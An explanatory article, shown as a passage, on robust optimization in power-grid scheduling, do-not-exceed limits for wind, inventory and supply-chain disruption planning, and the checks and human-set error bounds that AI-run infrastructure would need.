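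$$\min_{x\in X}\Big\{F(x)+\max_{d\in D}\;\min_{p\in\Omega(x,d)}c(p)\Big\}$$

The operator chooses a commitment x at cost F(x). The net loads d then take values in the uncertainty set D, and the operator finds the cheapest dispatch p that the running generators and the lines allow. In D, each load can deviate from its forecast within an interval, and a budget limits the sum of the deviations.

A computer solves such a problem in a loop. It finds the best commitment for a short list of load patterns, searches for the pattern that is worst for that commitment, and adds it to the list. The loop stops when the search finds no pattern worse than those on the list. The search is the hard part because it multiplies unknown loads by unknown prices.

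The test compared the robust schedule with a conventional schedule that used adjusted reserves, on ISO New England's system of 312 generating units. It simulated 1,000 sets of loads for each assumed distribution and charged $5,000 per megawatt-hour of constraint violation. For budgets in the recommended range, the robust schedule lowered the average dispatch cost by 1.86% to 6.96% and the total cost by 0.34% to 5.48%. Total cost includes starting the generators, on which the robust schedule probably spent more. Over the full range of budgets, the standard deviation of dispatch cost was 8 to 14 times higher with adjusted reserves than with the robust schedule.

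### How a cautious schedule can be cheaper on average

Suppose that running an extra plant costs 20,000 dollars a day. On 10% of days, demand exceeds the forecast by enough to leave 50 MWh unserved without the plant. At 5,000 dollars per unserved MWh, the shortage costs 250,000 dollars on each of those days, or 25,000 dollars a day averaged over all days. Running the plant every day therefore saves an average of 5,000 dollars a day, although it is not needed on nine days out of ten. The nominal schedule leaves the plant off because the forecast shows no shortage.

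The result depends on the penalty. At 3,000 dollars per MWh, the average loss falls to 15,000 dollars and the extra plant costs more than it saves. An operator who knew the true distribution could choose a schedule that does at least as well on average as any robust one. The robust schedule saves money only compared with one that relies on the forecast or holds its reserves in the wrong places.

The simulated loads in the 2013 test varied independently, so their deviations largely cancelled out. For 100 equal loads, a budget of 10 (the square root of the number of loads) lets ten loads rise by 10% at once, which raises the total by 1%. A heat wave that raises every load by 5% is far outside this uncertainty set. The test is therefore good evidence about local deviations that strain particular lines and generators, but much weaker evidence about shortages across a whole region.

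### Dispatch without foresight

Lorca, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Multistage Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Unit Commitment Problem*, found a flaw in the two-stage model. It sets the whole day's dispatch after all of that day's loads are known, but a real operator has to dispatch at noon without knowing the load at six.

In one example, two towns, A and B, each have a generator that currently produces 12 units. The line between the towns can carry 1 unit, and each generator can change its output by at most 1 unit per hour. Each town needs 12 units in the first hour. In the second hour they need 25 in total, and either town could need as much as 15. If A needs 15, its generator has to supply 14, so it must already produce 13 in the first hour. The same holds for B. But total demand in the first hour is 24, so the generators cannot both produce 13, and nobody knows yet which one should.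 The two-stage model still accepts the schedule as safe.

Lorca and colleagues replaced perfect foresight with affine rules, under which a generator's output in each hour depends only on loads the operator has already seen. They tested the method on a model of the Polish grid with 2,736 nodes. The duality method that worked for the haulier's truck would have needed more than 250 million extra variables. They instead added constraints only where a trial solution violated them, and with Γ = 1 they needed 727 of these constraints.

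The lack of foresight made little difference when the uncertainty set was small. Under the more realistic dispatch, the worst-case cost of the two-stage schedule was 0.6% higher than that of the multistage schedule at Γ = 0.5, but 25.7% higher at Γ = 3. Preparing the two-stage schedule for a larger uncertainty set than necessary reduced the gap to about 1%, so an operator can partly compensate for the flaw by being more cautious.

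They also simulated average performance, first with random demand alone and then with 140 wind farms added, using a year of wind data. The table shows each method at the setting that gave it the lowest average cost. Costs are in millions of dollars per day.

| Schedule | Average cost | Penalties included | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wind, conventional with 20% reserve | 9.41 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
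| No wind, two-stage robust | 9.36 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| No wind, multistage robust | 9.32 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| Wind, conventional with 30% reserve | 11.29 | 2.96 | 3.15 |
| Wind, two-stage robust | 8.62 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Wind, multistage robust | 8.52 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

Without wind, the multistage robust schedule saves about 1%, and nine tenths of the saving comes from avoided penalties. With wind it saves 24.5%, entirely from lower penalties. Excluding penalties, it costs $8.40 million, 0.8% more than the conventional schedule's $8.33 million. This extra cost is about $116 for each MWh of violations prevented. The robust schedule is worth its price if a missing megawatt-hour costs more than that, and estimates of what a blackout costs customers are usually in the thousands of dollars per MWh.

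The 24.5% saving is still probably too high for a real grid. The expected wind output came from average daily patterns, while a real operator has a weather forecast with smaller errors. Lorca and colleagues also tried reserves only up to 30%, and a larger reserve might have helped. The multistage schedule used its own robust dispatch method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of committing different generators.

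More reserve did not always help, however. Without wind, raising it from 10% to 15% of demand doubled the average penalty. If the 2,011 simulated loads were all the same size, their total would have a standard deviation of only 0.2%, so the system is very unlikely to have run short of total capacity. The penalties more likely arose because power could not reach the places that needed it or generators could not change their output fast enough, and a single system-wide reserve figure addresses neither problem.

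### Do-not-exceed limits for wind

Gordon van Welie, then chief executive of ISO New England, wrote in *ISO New England Develops Innovative Computer Modeling Application* (2016) that the company was putting the 2013 method into practice through *do-not-exceed limits* for wind farms. He mentioned no other use, so his article does not show that ISO New England commits its generators with the two-stage model.

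Before this change, wind farms usually ran freely, and staff had to tell them individually to cut output when a line was about to overload. According to ISO New England's *ISO-NE incorporates wind-powered resources into real-time dispatch*, the limits came into use on 25 May 2016, and the operator normally sends new ones every five minutes. A wind farm may produce any amount up to its limit. The calculation of this limit starts from the farm's economic output, given its price offer, its forecast and the capacity of the lines, then adds whatever more the grid can accept without violating a reliability constraint (ISO New England, 2022).

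*An evaluation of algorithms to solve for do-not-exceed limits for renewable resources* treats setting these limits as a two-stage robust problem. Instead of choosing a dispatch for a given range of wind output, the operator starts from a planned dispatch and looks for the largest range it can withstand. The limit can enforce the top of that range because wind farms can reduce their output in strong wind. They cannot raise it when the wind drops, so the operator still needs reserves for that.

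The largest range is not necessarily the most useful one. Qiu, Li and Wang (2015), in *Data-Driven Do-Not-Exceed Limits*, describe the original method as choosing lower and upper limits l_i and u_i for each wind farm to maximize

$$\sum_i \pi_i\,(u_i-l_i)$$

where π_i is the local electricity price. This favours wide ranges where power is expensive, regardless of how much wind is likely there. Qiu and colleagues instead chose the ranges that contained as many past forecast errors as possible. On a test grid with six nodes and two wind farms, their ranges contained 87.9% of actual wind outputs, compared with 37.5% for the original method. A grid this small can show that the weakness exists, but not how much wind power New England loses because of it.

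In the 2022 filing, the operator asked the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) for permission to apply the limits to solar plants from December 2023. By then, the region had more than forty solar plants connected to the transmission system, and over 150 projects were waiting to connect. The operator had no trouble with solar plants yet but wanted the rules in place before those projects connected.

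### Distributionally robust power flow

The original limits also assume a fixed dispatch, and a different dispatch might accept more wind. *Distributionally Robust Co-Optimization of Power Dispatch and Do-Not-Exceed Limits* (Ma, Jiang and Yan, 2018) chooses the dispatch and the limits together. Its model includes the flow on each transmission line and requires that wind output stay within the limits with at least a specified probability under every distribution in an ambiguity set. The set contains all distributions in which each wind farm's forecast error has the observed mean and variance and a single peak at the mean.

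Generators respond to forecast errors through affine rules, which suit a power grid unusually well because some generators already adjust their output automatically in proportion to the imbalance. Under these rules, the problem becomes a second-order cone program, as it does with an ellipsoidal uncertainty set.

Assuming that the error distribution has a single peak allows much tighter limits. Suppose the limits lie k standard deviations either side of the mean. For any distribution with the right mean and variance, the probability of an error outside them is at most 1/k². Gauss's inequality lowers this bound to 4/(9k²) if the distribution has a single peak at the mean and k is at least 1.15. The limits for one wind farm can then lie 3.0 standard deviations from the mean instead of 4.5 and still contain 95% of the errors. For a normal distribution, they would lie at 2.0.

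With many wind farms, the set again gives very conservative limits. It doesn't restrict how the farms' errors relate to each other, so in the worst case only one farm exceeds its limits at a time, and the probabilities add up. Keeping ten similar farms all within their limits 95% of the time then allows each farm to exceed its limits only 0.5% of the time, which requires limits of 9.4 standard deviations. If the errors were independent and normal, 2.8 would be enough. For a farm whose forecast error has a standard deviation of 10% of its capacity, limits of 9.4 standard deviations cover almost any output it could produce. Qiu and colleagues rejected distributionally robust limits partly because they were overly conservative, and calculations like this one support that objection unless the planner can add information about correlation.

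### What operators use in 2025 and 2026

Operators have mostly responded to larger forecast errors by buying new kinds of reserve. RTO Insider's *FERC Approves SPP Request for Uncertainty Product* (2022) reports that the federal regulator approved one such reserve for the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States. According to SPP (2024), the new products hold back capacity that can increase output later, so that a bad forecast does not use up the reserves meant for outages.

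Slides by Kathryn Dial show how the requirement follows from forecast errors:

$$\text{uncertainty reserve} = \text{planned ramp} + \text{97.5th percentile of the error} - \text{other upward reserves}$$

In the example, forecast net load rises from 28,000 to 29,000 MW between 1 pm and 2 pm, and the 97.5th percentile of the forecast error is 947 MW. The grid therefore needs 1,947 MW of flexible capacity for that hour. If other products supplied 1,500 MW, the operator would buy the remaining 447 MW as uncertainty reserve. The error component varies by hour and is 492 MW two hours later.

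Other operators adjust their reserves in similar ways. SPP has "normal" and "high" reserve levels, which it recalculates each season from past errors, according to slides published by the regional reliability organization MRO (2026). When its models predict unusual uncertainty, SPP switches to the high level before the day-ahead market closes. Baskin also describes SPP assessments for the next seven days that combine errors in load, wind and generator availability. The California grid operator's report, CAISO (2025), describes a flexible capacity requirement calculated by a regression on forecast data.

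Each of these requirements works like a robust constraint with a one-dimensional uncertainty set, in which the system's net load can exceed the forecast by up to a certain percentile of the forecast error. This is simple and fits existing software. But a 97.5th percentile, like value at risk, does not reflect the size of the errors beyond it. A system-wide total also does not guarantee that the reserve can be delivered where it is needed. *Constructing Deployment Scenarios for Reserve Deliverability via Adaptive Robust Optimization (2026)* is one of several recent papers on that problem.

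Schedules computed against a full uncertainty set are still a research subject. MISO, the operator for much of the Midwest, prototyped a robust version of its short-term commitment in 2013 and saw possible benefits but ran into computational difficulties. *Adaptive Robust Optimisation for Frequency-Constrained Market Clearing Problem (2026)* finds that at every uncertainty level it tested above the lowest, deterministic schedules cost 37% to 76% more in total than robust ones, and corrections after the day-ahead market cost two to five times as much. The paper reports that the savings from robust scheduling grow rapidly with the assumed level of uncertainty.

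### Solution time, prices and who pays

Operators must publish a schedule by a fixed hour every day. Lorca and colleagues needed 2 to 3.6 hours to solve most versions of the Polish problem, though on an ordinary personal computer in 2015. They considered this reasonable for day-ahead use, but it would leave little time to rerun the model if the inputs contained an error. *A Hybrid Decomposition Approach for Stochastic Unit Commitment with Combined-Cycle Generators (2026)* still describes the trade-off between robustness and solution time as critical, partly because data centres make demand more volatile.

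Speed now seems to be less of an obstacle for dispatch. *On the Viability of Stochastic Economic Dispatch (2023)* solved a model with many possible forecasts in under five minutes on a real, industry-sized grid. The model's savings were over 50% larger than those from reserves for flexible capacity. It averages over scenarios, whereas a robust model guards against the worst one, but both have to fit into the same five-minute cycle.

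Robust scheduling also causes pricing problems, which are harder to fix with faster computers. Suppose a robust schedule starts a plant in case demand is high. Running the plant costs 30,000 dollars, but demand turns out normal and it earns only 18,000. Its owner would refuse to take part without compensation, so the operator covers the 12,000-dollar loss with a *make-whole payment* and recovers the money from other market participants. These payments are not part of the energy price, so they give nobody a reason to build flexible plants. The extra plant also tends to lower the energy price, which reduces every other generator's income.

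The price of a reserve product can include part of this cost. In an example from SPP, a plant that is switched off offers 20 MW of uncertainty reserve. Starting it costs $100, keeping it on for an hour costs $50, and producing 10 MWh at $25 per MWh costs $250. Dividing the $400 total by 20 MW gives a cost-based offer of $20 per MW, so the reserve price can cover the expense of being ready.

*Flexible Ramping Product Procurement in Day-Ahead Markets (2024)* proposes a compromise that uses a model with many scenarios to set the reserve requirements and leaves the market software unchanged. In both case studies, this reduced total costs and make-whole payments compared with requirements set by the usual method. The scenario model must still be solved before the market clears, and its solution time depends on the number of scenarios.

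Consumers bear much of the risk when real-time prices jump. *Risk-Aware Security-Constrained Unit Commitment (2023)* therefore weighs day-ahead payments against a worst-case estimate of the extra payments consumers may face later. Its uncertainty set comes from *principal component analysis*, which finds patterns in how loads and wind farm output have varied together. This is a version of the factor model for errors with a common cause. In tests on data from New York's grid, the method protected consumers from high costs in adverse conditions.

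Transparency is another barrier. Anyone can check whether an operator bought 1,947 MW of flexible capacity. But if changing Γ from 1 to 2 determines which plants run and who gets paid, plant owners will want to know why the operator chose 2, and the theory does not provide a single right answer. Even the simpler methods are hard to audit. The California report found that the requirement for one group of areas was becoming less accurate, because the regression sometimes has to run before the operator knows which areas belong to the group.

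### Would a robust schedule have saved Texas?

The winter storm of February 2021 was a harder test than any of these simulations. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, had to cut off up to 20,000 MW of demand, and more than 4.5 million people lost power. A joint inquiry by FERC and the reliability organization NERC found that an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable for over two days. Across the wider region, freezing equipment caused about 44% of generator failures, and fuel problems, mostly gas that did not arrive, caused about 31%.

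The table compares that loss with the losses that several uncertainty sets would have allowed. The third row is calculated for 500 units of 150 MW, assuming each has an independent 5% chance of failing. The probability that more than 55 fail at once is then below one in a million.

| Uncertainty set | Largest loss of generation in the set |
|---|---|
| N-1, the largest single unit | about 1,400 MW |
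| The two largest units | about 2,750 MW |
| Independent failures, one in a million | 8,250 MW |
| ERCOT's extreme scenario for that winter | about 14,000 MW |
| Average loss during the storm | 34,000 MW |

The independent model predicts 25 failures with a standard deviation of about 5, but the actual loss corresponds to 227. No reasonable increase in the budget fixes this, because the model wrongly assumes that failures are unrelated. ERCOT's scenario was much better but still covered less than half the loss. Its extreme demand estimate of about 67,200 MW was also too low. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin estimated that demand would have reached about 76,800 MW without the blackouts.

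Planners had a precedent for treating cold as a common cause of generator failures. In February 2011, a cold spell disabled many of the state's generators, and ERCOT cut off 4,000 MW. But the 2021 cuts were five times as large, so an uncertainty set scaled to 2011 would probably also have been too small. A set based on engineering could have included the 2021 event, for example by letting every plant that lacked winter protection or secure fuel fail together below a certain temperature. Such a set would have been plausible before the storm, but it required information about gas suppliers that grid operators do not normally collect.

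Even the right uncertainty set would have done little to improve the day-ahead schedule. With 34,000 MW missing, ERCOT had no spare plants to commit, so a robust model would have had no feasible schedule. That warning could have helped the operator postpone maintenance and prepare for blackouts. Preventing most of the losses would have required decisions made months or years earlier about insulation, fuel storage and connections to neighbouring grids.

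The blackouts also made the fuel shortage worse. Some of the disconnected circuits powered gas wells and compressors, so cutting demand reduced the fuel available to the remaining power plants. A model that charges 5,000 dollars for each unserved megawatt-hour assumes that load cuts always work as a last resort. In Texas, the uncertainty set depended on which customers lost power, and many gas facilities had never registered as critical loads.

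## Robust methods in inventory and supply chains

Companies protect themselves against wrong demand forecasts mainly by holding extra stock. A robust inventory model sets the amount of stock without assuming a probability distribution for demand.

### Order rules for uncertain demand

Suppose a shop expects to sell 100 units a week, give or take 30. It orders every week and the goods arrive three weeks later, so each order has to last until the end of the fourth week. Let S be the stock on hand and on order, and D the demand over the four weeks. Each leftover unit costs h, and each unit the shop owes its customers costs p. The cost at the end of the fourth week is

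$$\max\{\,h(S-D),\; p(D-S)\,\}$$

If the budget of uncertainty allows Γ weeks to take their worst values, D lies within A = 30Γ of 400. A high S does worst when demand is low, and a low S does worst when demand is high. The best S makes these two costs equal:

$$S = 400 + \frac{p-h}{p+h}\,A$$

In *A Robust Optimization Approach to Inventory Theory* (2006), Bertsimas and Aurélie Thiele extended this result to many periods. They showed that the robust problem is the nominal problem with the demand forecast for each period k changed by (A_k − A_{k−1})(p−h)/(p+h), where A_k is the largest possible error in total demand up to period k. The solution is therefore a *base-stock policy*, under which each order brings the stock up to a target level. The older theory with known distributions leads to the same kind of policy, but computing it by dynamic programming becomes impractical for large supply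 chains.

The table shows the shop's average weekly cost for h = 1 and p = 3. Weekly demand is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15.

| Policy | Target level S | Independent weeks | All four weeks off by the same amount | Independent weeks, demand 20% above forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 400 | 48 | 96 | 240 |
| Best for independent weeks | 420 | 38 | 81 | 180 |
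| Robust, Γ = 2 | 430 | 40 | 77 | 152 |
| Robust, Γ = 4 | 460 | 61 | 80 | 78 |

With Γ = 2, the shop pays 5% more than the lowest possible average if demand is independent from week to week, and slightly less than it would under the second policy if demand in different weeks moves together. Full protection raises the average cost by 60% when weeks are independent, and it clearly saves money only if demand stays high. The last column overstates that benefit, because a shop would notice a 20% rise in demand within weeks and correct its forecast.

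### Commitments that adjust to demand

Suppliers want to know future orders early, while retailers want to wait until they have seen some demand. Under a flexible commitment contract, the retailer announces its orders in advance and pays a fee for each unit it later orders above or below those commitments. In *Retailer-Supplier Flexible Commitments Contracts* (2005), Ben-Tal and colleagues studied such contracts by minimizing the cost under the worst demand in an uncertainty set. They used affine decision rules to adjust each order to the demand observed so far.

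Suppose a retailer sells a seasonal product for two months, with demand between 80 and 120 units in each month. The first delivery covers the first month. At the end of the season, each leftover unit costs 1 and each missed sale costs 9. If the retailer fixes both orders in advance, ordering 232 units in total minimizes the worst-case cost, which is 72.

Suppose the retailer can change the second order for a fee of 0.5 per unit. It plans a total of 216 units and raises or lowers the second order by the full error in the first month's demand, so only the second month's error remains. The worst-case cost falls to 46, including a fee of up to 10. If all demands in the range are equally likely, the average cost also falls, from about 32.5 to 23. If the fee were much higher, the retailer would do better to commit to more units and adjust less.

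### Losing a supplier

Ambiguity sets suit demand errors well, because a shop gets a new observation of each product's demand every week. Supplier failures are much harder to estimate. If each of a carmaker's 4,400 supplier sites has a 0.5% chance of a long shutdown each year, the carmaker should expect 22 a year. But any one site has a 95% chance of going ten years without a shutdown, so the company has little idea where they will happen. Floods and port closures make the estimate harder still, since they stop many sites at once.

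Stock held against demand errors is also far too small to cover an eight-week supplier outage, which would remove 800 units. The most cautious shop in the table holds only 60 units above expected demand.

*Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes a method developed with Ford over three years. When the 2011 floods in Thailand hit one of its suppliers' suppliers, Ford idled global production of one of its most profitable product lines. Its managers estimated that a traditional risk analysis of all its direct suppliers' sites would take two or three years and be out of date by the time it was finished.

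The new method represents the supply chain as a network of sites and parts. Its inputs include stock levels, production capacities, profit margins and each site's *time to recover*, the time it needs to return to full operation after a disruption. A computer removes one site at a time for its time to recover, t, and works out Ford's best response. In the simpler version, this is the linear program

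$$\min_{y,\,l\,\ge 0}\;\sum_j f_j\,l_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i y_{ij}+l_j \ge d_j t - s_j,\qquad \sum_j y_{ij}\le c_i t$$

Here y_ij is the number of vehicles of model j that plant i builds, and l_j is the number of lost sales of that model. Model j has profit margin f_j, weekly demand d_j and stock s_j, and plant i has weekly capacity c_i. The sums include only the plants and links that still work. A larger version follows parts through several tiers of suppliers and limits the output of each product by its scarcest part.

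Suppose a carmaker sells 100 sedans and 100 trucks a week, earning 2,000 dollars per sedan and 6,000 per truck, and has 50 of each in stock. Each of its two plants can build 120 vehicles a week of either type. If one plant closes for four weeks, the company needs 700 new vehicles and can build 480. In the linear program's solution, the company forgoes 220 sedan sales and loses 440,000 dollars. Dividing the shortfall equally between the models would cost twice as much.

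Suppliers tend to be optimistic about their time to recover. Simchi-Levi and colleagues therefore also compute the *time to survive*, the longest outage that causes no lost sales. The program is the same except that it sets lost sales to zero and maximizes t. In the example, the time to survive is 1.25 weeks. A plant that promised to reopen within a week would appear harmless, but the carmaker should check that promise carefully because the time to survive is so short.

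### What Ford found

Of the 4,534 sites in one analysis, 2,773 would cause no lost production if disrupted, and 408 would have a very high impact. Elsewhere in the article, Simchi-Levi and colleagues count 2,600 sites with some impact, perhaps from a different run. The potential damage was unrelated to how much Ford spent at a site. For example, a shortage of one low-cost sensor could stop production of many vehicles, but the sensor had received little attention because Ford spent so little on it.

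Ford decided to give about 1,500 more sites a larger share of its risk-management resources. It had also been monitoring more than 400 sites that posed little risk. A two-week disruption at one of the sites newly classed as high-impact would cost Ford an estimated several hundred thousand to 2.5 billion dollars in revenue. The article does not measure how much Ford later saved.

The analysis needs no disruption probabilities because it assumes that the failure has already happened. The damage usually depends on how long the outage lasts rather than on its cause, and the same countermeasures often work against a fire, a strike or a flood. Ford still needs a rough probability to decide how much to spend. A backup that costs 1 million dollars a year and prevents a loss of 100 million pays for itself on average only if the yearly probability of the disruption is above 1%. Judging whether the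 probability exceeds 1% is easier than estimating it, and Ford needs to do so only for the sites where a failure would matter.

Like the N-1 rule for power grids, Ford's analysis covered the failure of one site at a time. The model can also remove several sites at once, but 4,400 sites form about 9.7 million pairs, so planners have to choose plausible combinations, such as all the sites on one flood plain. Simchi-Levi and colleagues suggest that Ford could save money by reducing stock where the time to survive is long, but some of that stock may be essential if a whole region fails.

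The model probably understates some losses. It assumes that Ford responds optimally, and it ignores processing times and the costs of rerouting parts and changing over production. Ford also has up to ten tiers of suppliers and much less information about the lower ones.

### What companies use

It is hard to tell how common such analyses are. Simchi-Levi and colleagues cite a 2003 study which found that most firms did little to prepare for rare, severe disruptions, but that was long before the COVID-19 pandemic. For routine orders, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ORPR*, say that companies commonly forecast demand, then feed the forecast into an optimization model or a simple rule. Under one such rule, called (s, S), a company waits until stock falls to s, then orders enough to bring it up to S.

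Ford's system for planning around outages of unknown length comes closest to robust optimization among the systems that Ford and the Chinese retailers Alibaba and JD.com have described. Managers list the possible durations in order of importance. The program finds the best plans for the first duration, then keeps those that do best for the second, and so on. The result is a Pareto-robust plan for the listed durations.

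Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepStock* that by October 2025 a reinforcement learning system managed replenishment for all the products Alibaba sells on its Tmall platform, covering over a million combinations of product and warehouse. A neural network produces five coefficients, which multiply recent demand, longer-term demand, two forecasts and a constant. The sum is a target stock level, and the system orders the difference between this target and the stock on hand or on its way. This is a base-stock policy whose target adapts to the product and the season.

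Alibaba trains the system to reduce a weighted combination of the average stockout rate (the share of days that end with a product out of stock) and the average turnover time (average stock divided by average daily sales). According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, one percentage point of the stockout rate counts as much as about two days of turnover time. Xie and colleagues report that this system generally did best in Alibaba's routine offline tests.

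Zhao and colleagues tested an ordering system in a field trial with a control group at JD.com in September 2025. The system first learns to imitate orders from an optimization model, then improves on them by reinforcement learning. It managed 331 snack and pastry products in 3,899 combinations of product and distribution centre. Compared with JD.com's existing algorithm, it cut holding costs by 30% and turnover time by 5.27 days. The in-stock rate also rose by 2.29%, so the system did not simply trade availability for lower stock. But the trial lasted only a month and did not count losses from stockouts.

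*Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues at Amazon, 2025) applies learned policies to classical problems, including perishable goods and ordering from two suppliers. The policies learn only from historical data that a retailer would have.

### Average costs and rare losses

Alibaba's measures give no extra weight to rare, large losses. If 100 products are each out of stock on two scattered days out of 100, the stockout rate is 2%. It is also 2% if two products are out of stock for all 100 days and the rest never run out. A customer can wait a day for most products, but a factory that needs one of the two missing products could close. A day with one missed sale also adds as much to the rate as a day with 10,000.

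Training with CVaR would give severe shortages more weight, but only if they occur in the data. Alibaba compared training methods on 55,000 product histories of 90 days each. If those histories cover the same few months, they all reflect the same port conditions, however many products there are. An engineer would have to add simulated outages, perhaps based on times to recover like Ford's.

Because of supply shortages during the pandemic, Alibaba could not count on receiving everything it ordered, and an earlier learned system dealt mainly with this problem. The simulation behind the current system assumes that every order arrives in full after a fixed delay. Xie and colleagues warn that the policy may keep too little stock if delivery times are highly random. They argue that the simpler model has been worthwhile because it is easier to train on, and they point to the system's success in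 practice.

Shorter turnover times also reduce protection against lost supply. Turnover time is roughly how long the stock would last if deliveries stopped, so after a cut of 5.27 days, the average product would run out about five days sooner. This does little harm if the system removed stock mainly from products that had far too much. Retailers could check this by computing the time to survive for important products before and after the change.

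### When others bear part of the loss

Even a company with good estimates may spend too little on protection, because it counts only its own losses. Suppose a chip supplier sells to three carmakers and has a 2% chance each year of a shutdown that would cost the supplier 20 million dollars and each carmaker 100 million. A backup production line costs 3 million a year. The supplier's expected loss is 0.4 million a year, so it doesn't build the line. Each carmaker expects to lose 2 million a year, so none would pay for the line alone, although together they expect to lose 6 million. Each would also prefer that a rival paid, since the line would keep all three supplied.

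A robust model that minimizes only the company's own worst-case loss does not solve this problem. A contract can help by requiring the supplier to pay each carmaker 50 million after a shutdown, which would raise the supplier's expected loss to 3.4 million and lead it to build the line. But a supplier worth 60 million could not pay the full 150 million, and bankruptcy would limit its expected loss to about 1.2 million.

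Ford has the least influence over suppliers whose parts are cheap but essential, because it buys too little from them to demand a second site. Simchi-Levi and colleagues suggest designing vehicles around standardized parts, so that Ford buys more from each supplier and can ask for more in return. They also note that when a supplier fails, several manufacturers may compete for the same backup, so a plan that works for one company may fail if its rivals have the same one.

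Competition can also increase spending on preventing stoppages. If only one carmaker has to stop production and loses 100 million dollars in profit, its rivals may gain 80 million from customers who switch. The industry as a whole would then lose only 20 million, so the carmaker would have reason to spend more on avoiding the stoppage than the industry's loss would justify.

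## What adoption in AI-run infrastructure would require

Infrastructure operators mostly use AI to forecast and advise, and seldom let it act alone. Power grid operators routinely use machine learning to forecast demand, wind and sunshine. In 2025, the California grid operator announced a trial of Genie, a language-model program that summarizes equipment outage reports for staff. Laboratories have let AI control grids, but mainly in simulation. RTE, the French transmission operator, has run competitions in which programs learn to keep a simulated grid working by rerouting power. The best-documented cases of direct control are still the cooling plants of data centres and buildings.

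A learned controller is advising grid operators, rather than controlling the grid, only if they can realistically reject its decisions. A grid with 312 generating units and a new dispatch every five minutes needs about 90,000 output settings a day. A person who spent one second on each would need 25 hours. Some disturbances leave no time for approval. Large computing sites can cut their demand or start to oscillate within seconds, according to the *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards. Operators who approve a learned controller's decisions therefore depend on automatic checks.

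Robust methods could provide checks on AI-run infrastructure, but to use them an operator would need a bound on the learned component's errors, someone to set the size of the uncertainty set, enough computing time, tests under conditions outside that set, and a fallback.

### Error bounds and who sets them

The uncertainty bound has to come from a physical model or from tests, and grid operators have neither for some of their fastest-growing customers. NERC examined 33,282 MW of operating data-centre load. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that grid models could not predict how 77% of it would behave during a disturbance.

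Past events are a poor substitute for a model of how much demand a grid could suddenly lose. On 22 July 2026, data centres in northern Virginia moved about 3,800 MW of demand from the grid to backup generators within two minutes, according to PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States. The two earlier events, in July 2024 and February 2025, involved about 1,500 MW each. A planner who had prepared for twice that amount would still have been about 800 MW short.

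Listing the sites and adding up their maximum loads gives a safer bound. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports figures from the local utility, Dominion, that put the maximum load of the two affected clusters at 4,248 and 2,186 MW. If every site in both clusters disconnected at its maximum, the grid would lose 6,434 MW of load. This bound requires no probabilities and no record of past events. But preparing for a loss that large is expensive, and someone has to decide whether the expense is justified.

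A learned controller should not choose its own uncertainty set. If its training rewards low cost and it also estimates the set, training will favour a set that is too small, because a small set saves money on every day without a large disturbance.

NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert to grid companies, leaves it to human planners to identify credible events in which many computing sites disconnect from the grid at once. Planners should then tell grid operators how much load could be lost. NERC also wants them to repeat their studies when a site grows, changes its electrical settings or switches to a very different use, such as AI training instead of cryptocurrency mining.

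### Learned solvers with built-in guarantees

Neural networks can shorten computing times by learning to approximate an optimization program's solutions. An unrestricted network may propose a dispatch that does not match demand. *End-to-End Feasible Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Economic Dispatch* (Chen, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2023) adds a repair step. If the proposed outputs p_i add up to less than the demand D, every generator moves the same fraction of the way to its maximum, P_i:

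$$p_i' = p_i + \eta\,(P_i - p_i), \qquad \eta = \frac{D-\sum_i p_i}{\sum_i P_i-\sum_i p_i}$$

Suppose two generators with maximum outputs of 100 and 300 MW receive proposed outputs of 80 and 200 MW, and demand is 310 MW. Then η = 0.25, so each generator adds a quarter of its unused capacity, and the repaired outputs are 85 and 225 MW. If the proposed total is too high, the repair lowers the outputs towards the generators' minimums. The repair takes almost no time, and the network trains with it in place, as with the projection that keeps a learned controller stable. But the method penalizes overloaded transmission lines without ruling them out, so it does not guarantee that the power can reach customers.

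Feasibility for one forecast does not make a dispatch robust. In some problems, such as the haulier's truck, duality can provide a robust guarantee with little computation, because every permitted dual solution gives a large enough buffer for the chosen uncertainty set. A neural network only has to predict the dual variable p, and the program can then calculate each q_j directly. A bad prediction wastes capacity but does not break the guarantee. In the example with three goods, where the truck needs a buffer of 8 kg, predicting p = 3.5 gives 8.5 kg.

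Robust optimization loses its guarantee if a neural network replaces the exact search for the worst case. In robust unit commitment, a neural network can safely propose which generators to switch on, because an exact search then checks the plan against the most harmful load pattern. If a neural network does that search instead and misses the pattern, the program can stop early with a schedule that only appears robust. Operators should therefore use learned shortcuts to find plans and an exact method, or a proven bound, to check them.

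Language models could help with a different bottleneck, the shortage of people who can formulate robust problems. Bertsimas and Margaritis tested ChatGPT on formulating such problems in *Robust and Adaptive Optimization under a Large Language Model Lens* (2025), but results from models of that time are a poor guide to how current models perform.

A program can check part of a language model's work. For a proposed truck load, it can add the Γ largest possible excesses to the listed weight and compare the total with the limit, which would expose many mistakes in the algebra. It cannot check whether the uncertainty set fits the warehouse. If a manager writes that weights may be wrong by 1 kg, a language model could reasonably assume that the errors are independent. If one faulty scale weighed everything, a budget Γ based on that assumption would be far too small, and checking the algebra would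 not reveal the problem.

### Tests and fallbacks

Tests outside the set need to reproduce how a system fails. NERC recommends that, where possible, grid companies test a new data centre by raising and lowering its voltage by at least 10% with the computers running. A 10% change is much milder than the drop a nearby fault can cause. In the July 2024 event, voltages in the affected area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal, according to NS Energy's *NERC on Data Centres and Grid Voltage Disturbances*. The line's automatic attempts to reconnect also produced six faults in 82 seconds.

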